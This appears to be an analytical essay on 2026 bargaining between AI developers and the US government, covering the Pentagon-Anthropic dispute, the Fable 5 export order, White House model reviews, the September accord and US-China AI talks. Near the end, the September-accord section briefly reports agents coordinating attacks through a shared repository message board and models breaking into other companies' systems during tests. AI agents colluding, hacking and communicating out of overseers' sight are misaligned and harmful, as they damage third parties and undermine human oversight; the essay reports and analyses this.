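Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It won the California case, in which the judge suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them illegal on 27 August. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the law in question was meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

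Anthropic has so far lost in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. It upheld the designation on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not require hostile intent because the law at issue in Washington covers risks from "any person". The third judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

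On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

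The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. The Washington majority said it was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, which would mean that Anthropic could not have refused without being punished. The California judge said it was Anthropic's public criticism, and thought the government might have quietly made a deal after punishing the company. On her account, a company that refused in private might have lost only the contract.

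Neither court could give Anthropic the deal it wanted. Even the California judge said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so a complete victory in court would only make Anthropic better off if it had no deal.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, for selected organizations, had fewer. The US government and UK AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

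At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

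The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the report did not justify a recall, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It disputed the evidence and the procedure, but had already accepted that officials should sometimes have the final say over a release. In its talks with the Pentagon, it would not accept the same for the military's use of Claude.

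The government probably asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before issuing the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted such requests. If so, the legal order changed Anthropic's behavior within hours. Anthropic could refuse a voluntary request and keep selling the model, but after the order it would earn nothing from Fable without an agreement.

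### From Amodei to Brown

Amodei had led the talks with the Pentagon but took a hands-off role in those with the Commerce Department. Tom Brown, another co-founder of Anthropic, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that this reduced friction.

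This account is plausible, since Hegseth had accused Amodei by name of "duplicity", and officials may have found it easier to compromise with someone they had not denounced. But it comes from unnamed people, and other evidence suggests that Amodei could negotiate with officials. The California judge described his private exchanges with the Pentagon as respectful. In April he had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials about an earlier version of Mythos.

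Anthropic also did not have to end its fight with the Pentagon first. It was suing the Pentagon while negotiating with another department. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of the company on 3 June, and Anthropic had filed another challenge by 18 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. By then the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

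Lutnick lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a public post, Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. That wording implied that developers needed the government's approval to release a model, although no law required it.

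### What Anthropic agreed to

Under the terms Lutnick gave, Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Anthropic described its promises in more detail. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the tests. It would tell the government about serious weaknesses and misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It also promised to provide computing power for government testing and research, and to work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard.

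Much of this extended what Anthropic was already doing under its agreement with CAISI. The more immediate concession was a new safeguard, which Anthropic trained during the talks. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

The settlement sets out duties for the parties, but it is voluntary because neither side announced a legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic still had a strong reason to comply, since the government could issue another export order. It is unclear how much the government gained beyond the new safeguard, because the promise of earlier access did not specify a number of days or clearly define which models it covered.

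The two disputes compare as follows.

| | Pentagon contract | Export order |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Collapse | Voluntary agreement with named duties |
| What the government wanted | The right to use Claude for any lawful purpose | Safeguards that officials considered adequate |
| Government's options without a deal | Switch to other suppliers and punish Anthropic | Keep the ban in place |
| Anthropic's options without a deal | Lose the contract and fight the penalties in court | Keep the models offline, find a way to check nationality, or sue |
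| Perceived power | Neither side observable | Anthropic weak, government not observable |

Even the unusually good record of the Pentagon talks doesn't show whether either side felt strong. Hegseth claimed strength when he mentioned other suppliers, but he was speaking to the person he was trying to persuade. Amodei's offers to help the Pentagon switch suppliers show that he could accept losing the contract, but not what he thought would happen to the rest of the business. The coding rules exclude the most revealing documents because they were written after the government publicly ended the talks on 27 February. Hours after the announcement, Amodei wrote an internal memo, later leaked, that criticized the Pentagon and OpenAI. Michael sent his "very close" email five days after the talks ended.

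On the first day of the export ban in June, Anthropic said it was trying to restore access "as soon as possible". This counts as an admission of weakness because it showed the government that delay was hurting the company. But Anthropic was also reassuring its customers, so this reading is less certain. The new safeguard also suggests weakness, since Anthropic accepted its drawbacks to fix a problem the company considered minor. However, the safeguard was part of the settlement, so using it as evidence to explain the settlement would be circular.

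### What delay cost each side

Losing the Pentagon contract alone would have cost Anthropic little. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly $5 million over the 19 days that Fable 5 was offline. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it had filed confidentially to go public. A 0.1% fall in that valuation would have been almost five times the contract's full value. Nobody has published an estimate of what the June shutdown cost.

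Anthropic told the California court that the Pentagon's full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had already replaced Claude in work for the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue estimate may be high because it comes from a court filing. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion in its share sale on 19 November. But even a fraction of the claimed loss would have far exceeded the contract's value.

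The Pentagon could bear a collapse fairly easily. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break, and the phase-out period gave officials time to replace Claude. But they lost a model they had praised and used on classified work, and they seem to have wanted it back, judging by Michael's email in March.

On the Commerce Department's side, delay mostly harmed other Americans. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had been using Mythos to look for security flaws. Lutnick let a group of American organizations have the newer version four days before he lifted the other restrictions, which suggests that officials cared about this harm.

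Officials may also have worried about helping Chinese competitors, but the evidence is thin. A Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI", and Lutnick also spoke of American leadership, but neither statement named China. Anthropic had said that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could already do what worried officials about Fable 5. If that was right, foreigners could still get the capability while the ban kept an American product off the market.

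There is even less evidence that investors were worried about China. Bove describes a race with OpenAI to sell shares and the danger that the government could switch off Anthropic's models at any time. Either could have made Anthropic eager to settle, even without Chinese rivals.

### Why only one of the talks succeeded

Larger potential losses from delay are the simplest explanation for the June settlement, and they probably explain its speed. But the size of the possible loss cannot fully explain why the two disputes ended differently, because in February Anthropic refused the Pentagon despite an explicit threat to much of its business.

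The timing and certainty of the loss may matter more. Anthropic's actual estimate is unknown, but suppose it expected the Pentagon's penalties to cost $3 billion if they stood, and thought there was an 80% chance that a court would block them. Its expected loss from refusing would be $600 million, or $2.4 billion if it put that chance at 20%. A company confident of winning in court might refuse where a less confident one would give in, even if both cared equally about the two limits.

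In June, the loss began the same evening as the export order, and a court could hardly have acted in time to prevent it. Anthropic had won its first injunction against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after suing. At that pace, the first ruling in a lawsuit over the export order would have come around the time the government lifted the order.

The second explanation is that the Pentagon dispute was about a principle that neither side could divide. Both sides described it that way. Anthropic said giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of its founding, and Hegseth said his position would never change.

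Yet the parties had found things to trade. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, and the two sides were still revising the wording in March. Michael later told the court that at a December meeting Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions even to its two limits, if the Pentagon called the company for permission each time. This could have been a compromise over which uses to allow, but Anthropic would still have decided each request, and Hegseth objected to that kind of veto.

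The right to make the final decision was probably harder to divide than the list of uses. The Pentagon could have allowed Anthropic to prohibit one use and not another, but they could not both have the final say over the same operation. Fearon's doubts about indivisible issues still apply, because the two sides could have agreed on a neutral adviser or defined each prohibited use narrowly. They may have been close to such an agreement on 4 March, although Michael's email doesn't show which side had changed its position.

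The third explanation is that Anthropic could meet the Commerce Department's demand with engineering. It built a new safeguard in about two weeks, and CAISI could test whether it worked. The Pentagon wanted the contract changed, and no new safeguard could meet that demand.

The Pentagon's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly train a model to follow its own moral judgments whatever the contract said. If officials really believed this in February, they faced a commitment problem, because a signed contract would not have removed the worry. But Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation, so the argument may have been mainly a legal defense.

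The third explanation for why a deal was possible in June seems the strongest. Officials wanted something they could check, and Anthropic could provide it without giving up a principle it had defended for months. Both sides then stood to lose from delay, so they had a reason to finish quickly. Anthropic also wanted clearer rules. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified review process.

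Comparing two negotiations is not enough to fully separate these explanations, because the departments, negotiators and issues all differed. The second negotiation was also not independent of the first, because by June Anthropic had seen this administration carry out a threat and officials had seen the company win an injunction. Anthropic may have settled partly because it now took the government's threats more seriously. If so, the failed contract helped produce the later agreement, and a developer without that experience might have held out longer over the same export order.

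## The White House release reviews and the September 2026 accord

Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That order had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Sixteen months later, Trump's officials were asking developers for early access to the models themselves.

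Anthropic's Mythos caused much of the change. According to TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted safeguards against models that could help attackers, especially those targeting banks. David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, opposed him. Trump's supporters were also divided, and in May more than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, urged him to make testing mandatory. A voluntary review probably looked like a way to respond without seeming to regulate.

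### The cancelled signing

The draft order would have let developers give the government early access to their most capable models, but the two sides disagreed about how long officials should have. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one version allowed up to 90 days and that some companies preferred about 14. Broadband Breakfast, citing the New York Times, reports that the draft itself gave a range of 14 to 90 days.

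Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the order might have been a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

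This was a failure of approval at home, in Putnam's sense. OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing the order with the White House, and officials had a text ready, but Trump refused to sign it. The episode also shows that developers weren't a single party. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Zuckerberg and Sacks as key figures in the lobbying against the order, which rival companies had helped to shape.

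Mondaq's *The AI safety executive order that wasn't* notes that even a framework without penalties did not survive the industry's objections. But if Fearon is right that parties seldom bargain hard over terms they can ignore, companies that pressed for 14 days instead of 90 probably expected a "voluntary" review to be hard to skip.

### Thirty days

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR identifies two notable differences. The government would get a model for at most 30 days instead of 90, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials to consult. If the companies wanted 14 days, the government had given up 60 of the 76 days separating the two positions.

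The shorter period may also have suited the government. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has the staff for long reviews, and cite a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. At that rate, CAISI would be reviewing six models at any time if reviews took 90 days, and about two if they took 30. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press figure, and reports an estimate that CAISI needs $84 million.

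The order, which the Federal Register printed in full, sets out a process in stages. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking abilities. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Some news reports described the 30 days as the period before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage may last, so the public could wait considerably longer.

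Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The May draft contained the same clause, so the companies didn't win it in the final days. The clause prevents officials from using this part of the order to create a licensing system, but it doesn't limit their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

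The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model met the classified threshold, and that those who stayed out could face informal pressure.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Officials thought the model had "Mythos-like" capability, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed the model with Sam Altman and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before a wider release.

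OpenAI agreed but objected to the method. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer", which was "not our preferred long term model". In a public post on 26 June, the company said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems.

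The wide release came on 9 July, 13 days after that post. Altman then called the process "very productive", though he had good reason to stay friendly with officials who would review his next model. Axios reported that the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's account, unless officials approved the early customers and took no formal position on everyone else. The wording matters to the administration because a required approval would look much like the licensing it disclaimed in its order.

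Anthropic had put Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July, and on 21 July Google said it had shown the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. None of the three companies had a published standard to work from. One person familiar with the Anthropic case told Axios that the export order might have been avoided if the two sides had agreed beforehand how serious a safeguard bypass must be to justify intervention. If so, the June dispute arose partly from the lack of a common measure of severity, which a clearer view of each other's bargaining power wouldn't have supplied.

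### Was the framework finished?

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. In early July Stan relayed a Financial Times report that standards on benchmarks, timelines and access at home and abroad could arrive within a week, but they didn't. On 29 July Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close, but that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was truly voluntary.

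Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to the White House on 4 August to discuss the evaluation framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that they had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether this was final. Two days later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. The White House had no plans to publish it. By early August, then, the largest companies had probably accepted a version of the framework, but no public text shows that it was finished.

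Unnamed sources have described some of the accord's terms. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, though it doesn't clearly define either term. A developer can submit such a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of it.

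The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American developers of these models disagree about whether the exclusion helps them, because it spares them a review but may lead customers to prefer models that the government has examined. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

Asking for launch-ready models leaves another gap. A company may use and test a model internally for months before launch, and a review in the last 30 days comes too late to prevent an accident during those months.

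The framework belongs in the third grade because its terms aren't public. People who otherwise disagree about regulation complained about the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that only technology companies knew what was in the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

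### The September accord

OpenAI researchers later traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, in a talk that Nolan summarizes. Agents struggling with their assigned tasks had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial attacks and divided the work. In August Meta became the third developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during a test.

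The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for a global slowdown in developing advanced models, and that Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Trump rejected a slowdown because he didn't want China to take the lead.

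Competition can explain why companies would request limits that the government doesn't want to impose. Suppose each developer values more caution at 5. It would lose 10 by slowing down alone, because rivals would take its customers, but only 3 if all developers slowed down together. No developer would then slow down alone, but all of them would accept a rule that applied to everyone. In that situation, a government that refuses to legislate denies developers something they want. The developers' public calls for limits are weak evidence that they were in that situation, since they risk little by asking for limits that the president has already ruled out.

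On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration and the companies met again on 3 December to set dates. The table lists the accord's four points, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, and the dates that CNA and Sputnik reported.

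| What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed | 31 December 2026 |
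| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the controls and receives the reports | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The wording on hacking clearly reflects the summer's incidents. The accord also covers training, so it applies before a model is ready to launch, a period the reported review framework largely misses. But none of its four points gives the government access to a model or requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

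The accord states no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply with audits of very different depth. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

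The September text set duties but no deadlines, so nobody could have said when a company was late. The December dates put the accord firmly in the second grade. The promised plan for technical controls will be the easiest part to check because the companies agreed to announce it. The minimum standards will be much harder to judge because each company writes its own.

### Three bills that would bind

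By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills on advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House (discussion draft) | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
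| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | The model meets government safety standards | The government grants a license | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model |

SAFE goes furthest. It would require testing before a company uses a model internally and before release, and would hold developers liable when a model takes unintended actions against others. CAISI could also require a company to set and follow limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, which is close to a legal version of the slowdown Amodei proposed.

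SAFE would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if it became law at the end of January 2027, when the accord's last deadline falls, those other provisions would not apply until the end of July 2028.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. Without the relief that the original FRONTIER Act offered, a developer has less to gain from supporting a bill, unless it wants its rivals held to the same minimum rules or fears a stricter law. Trump could also veto any of the three, and his views on regulation make that a serious risk.

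### A substitute for law or a first draft

On one view, the accord forestalls legislation. The companies can tell Congress that outside auditors are already checking their controls, and members who dislike regulation can wait for the results. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that voluntary measures were as far as this administration's AI policy would go. Trump's remark about self-policing is consistent with their assessment.

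The opposite view is that the accord prepares companies for a law by getting them used to duties that Congress can later make binding. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". There is a precedent from 2023, when 15 leading companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden. UPI's *White House announces new AI actions as Apple signs on* (2024) says his executive order that October "built on" them. The order also made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 later turned another voluntary promise, to publish safety plans, into a legal duty.

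The voluntary commitments laid the groundwork for Biden's order, but Trump repealed it less than 15 months after it was issued. Shortly before the repeal, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked 16 companies whether they would keep their earlier promises, and only some explicitly said yes.

The companies' signatures don't show whether they expected the accord to make a strict law less likely or to become the model for a milder one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it 20, for an expected cost of 8. Complying with the accord costs 2. If signing cuts the chance of the law to 25%, the developer's total expected cost is 7. If signing instead raises the chance of a law to 50%, but Congress copies the accord and the law costs only 10, the total is again 7. The developer should sign in both cases, since 7 is less than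 the expected cost of 8 without signing.

The three bills are also weak evidence that the accord is already leading to a law. They appeared within weeks of an election the Democrats won, and they would grant powers the accord doesn't include. The summer's incidents could have led to both the accord and the bills. Better evidence will come when Congress considers a bill that requires the accord's four steps and adds penalties. Companies that see the accord as a first draft of a law should have little reason to oppose such a bill.

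### Requests from a government that can block a model

The GPT-5.6 request came about two weeks after the export order shut down Fable 5, so OpenAI had just seen what officials could do if a model worried them.

Suppose holding back a model for two weeks costs a developer 10 and an export order would cost it 60. The developer should comply if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than one in six. In May it might reasonably have thought that chance was close to zero. If it put the chance at one in three after the Fable order, the expected cost of refusing would be 20, even though the request was worded the same way. A voluntary request like this can have more force than some laws. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, while an export order can stop all sales of a model.

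OpenAI may have complied for other reasons, since it agreed with officials that GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted voluntarily. Still, OpenAI gave up almost two weeks of wide sales while saying it disliked the process. This suggests the company thought refusing would hurt it, which under the coding rules supports a tentative "weak" entry for OpenAI in the framework talks that followed. OpenAI's compliance can't count as evidence for coding the GPT-5.6 request itself, because agreeing to the limits ended that negotiation.

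| Negotiation | Grade | Perceived power |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order, May 2026 | Collapse | Neither side observable |
| Limits on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Voluntary, with named duties | Neither side observable |
| Review framework, August 2026 | Talks or principles only | OpenAI weak, other developers and government not observable |
| White House accord, September to December 2026 | Voluntary, with dates | Neither side observable |
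| Federal bills, still open in December 2026 | Talks only | Neither side observable |

The threat of an export order encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes an order less likely. Anthropic let the government help test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the order still came three days after launch. In the example, if complying reduced the chance of an order only from one in three to one in four, it would cost the developer 10 and save it 5, so the developer should refuse. The government would get more cooperation if it could promise not to block a model that had passed its review, but the June order contains no such promise. That is likely one reason OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both just lost sales to case-by-case decisions, asked that month for a codified process.

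## The United States and China: talks without a binding agreement

The US government can stop an American developer from offering a model to foreigners, but it needs the Chinese government's cooperation to make a Chinese developer test a model or delay its release. The two governments have discussed AI on and off since 2024. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to set up a way to warn each other about incidents and, at least orally, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

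### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from both countries first met to discuss the risks of AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva, but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. Little more followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

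In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The first session took place in September during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two sides agreed to hold another by the end of November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain.

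The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the only part of the talks that directly concerns pre-release testing.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", a narrower rule that might leave smaller actions to machines. The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control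 AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Both governments had put their 2024 statement in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

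Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced an AI agreement to sign there. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any new understanding would therefore probably be between the two countries alone.

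| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of practices, but no published text commits either side to one |
| Incident warnings | Both sides agreed to set up a channel, without publicly defining an incident |
| Military AI | Bessent described an oral agreement, and neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance |
| Limits on training or capabilities | No agreement |
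| Inspections or access to unreleased models | No agreement |
| Mandatory disclosure of test results | No agreement |

These results belong in the third grade, talks or principles only. An outsider could at most check whether the officials met again by the end of November, and even that is unclear. A promise to meet also does not oblige anyone to test or disclose anything.

### Who is ahead, and for how long?

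American officials openly claim that the United States leads in AI. Chinese officials more often describe the two countries as the leading powers without saying which is ahead. The table draws on The Standard, The Straits Times and VOA, and on Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* and Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

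| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent | The world's "two AI superpowers" would start talking |
| 19 May | Guo Jiakun, Chinese foreign ministry | China and the United States are "two leading AI powers" |
| September | Trump | He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership |
| November, in Shenzhen | Trump | The United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" |
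| 20 November | Bessent | The United States is "obviously" ahead and "must stay ahead", while China is "probably many years behind" in chips |
| 20 November | Trump | China is second, and "whoever wins SI wins" |

"SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.

Independent estimates also put the United States ahead in both models and chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in late 2025 that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and forecast that the gap would grow. McGuire supports export controls, but he based his forecast partly on Huawei's own plans. Neither estimate covers unreleased models.

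The two governments may therefore agree on who leads today but could still disagree about how that lead will change. If Washington expects its lead to grow while Beijing expects to catch up, mutual optimism could rule out any deal to limit AI development. If both expect the American lead to last, a deal should be easier to reach.

China's small chip orders are some evidence that it expects to catch up. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy with a license, but Bessent says they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own. Passing up better chips puts those companies at a disadvantage. But Beijing may just not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, in which case its decision would reflect distrust of Washington more than confidence about catching up.

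At his May meeting with Trump, Xi asked whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The phrase refers to the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. His use of it suggests he thinks the balance of power could change, but he has used it for more than a decade, so it is weak evidence of what he now expects from AI.

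Neither side's perceived power is observable under the coding rules. Trump and Bessent had good reason to claim strength to an American audience whether or not they believed it, and there is no Chinese statement of what Beijing expects to get if the talks fail.

### Fear of a shift in power

American policy on chips is better evidence that Washington worries about losing its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centers. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licenses, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The Treasury, the department responsible for negotiating with China on AI, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according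 to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Powell's theory predicts this kind of behavior from a country that is ahead but expects its rival to gain ground. Trump's claim that "whoever wins SI wins" also implies a large shift in power. A winner that could take nearly everything would be well past the break-even point in the earlier two-round example, so neither country could trust the other's promise to share.

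But Trump doesn't consistently act as though he fears such a shift. HeadTopics also reports that he suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once newer ones had replaced them. He would be less likely to offer that if he thought China was about to overtake the United States. He has also argued that if American companies don't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", so he may think strict controls would speed up the shift they are meant to prevent.

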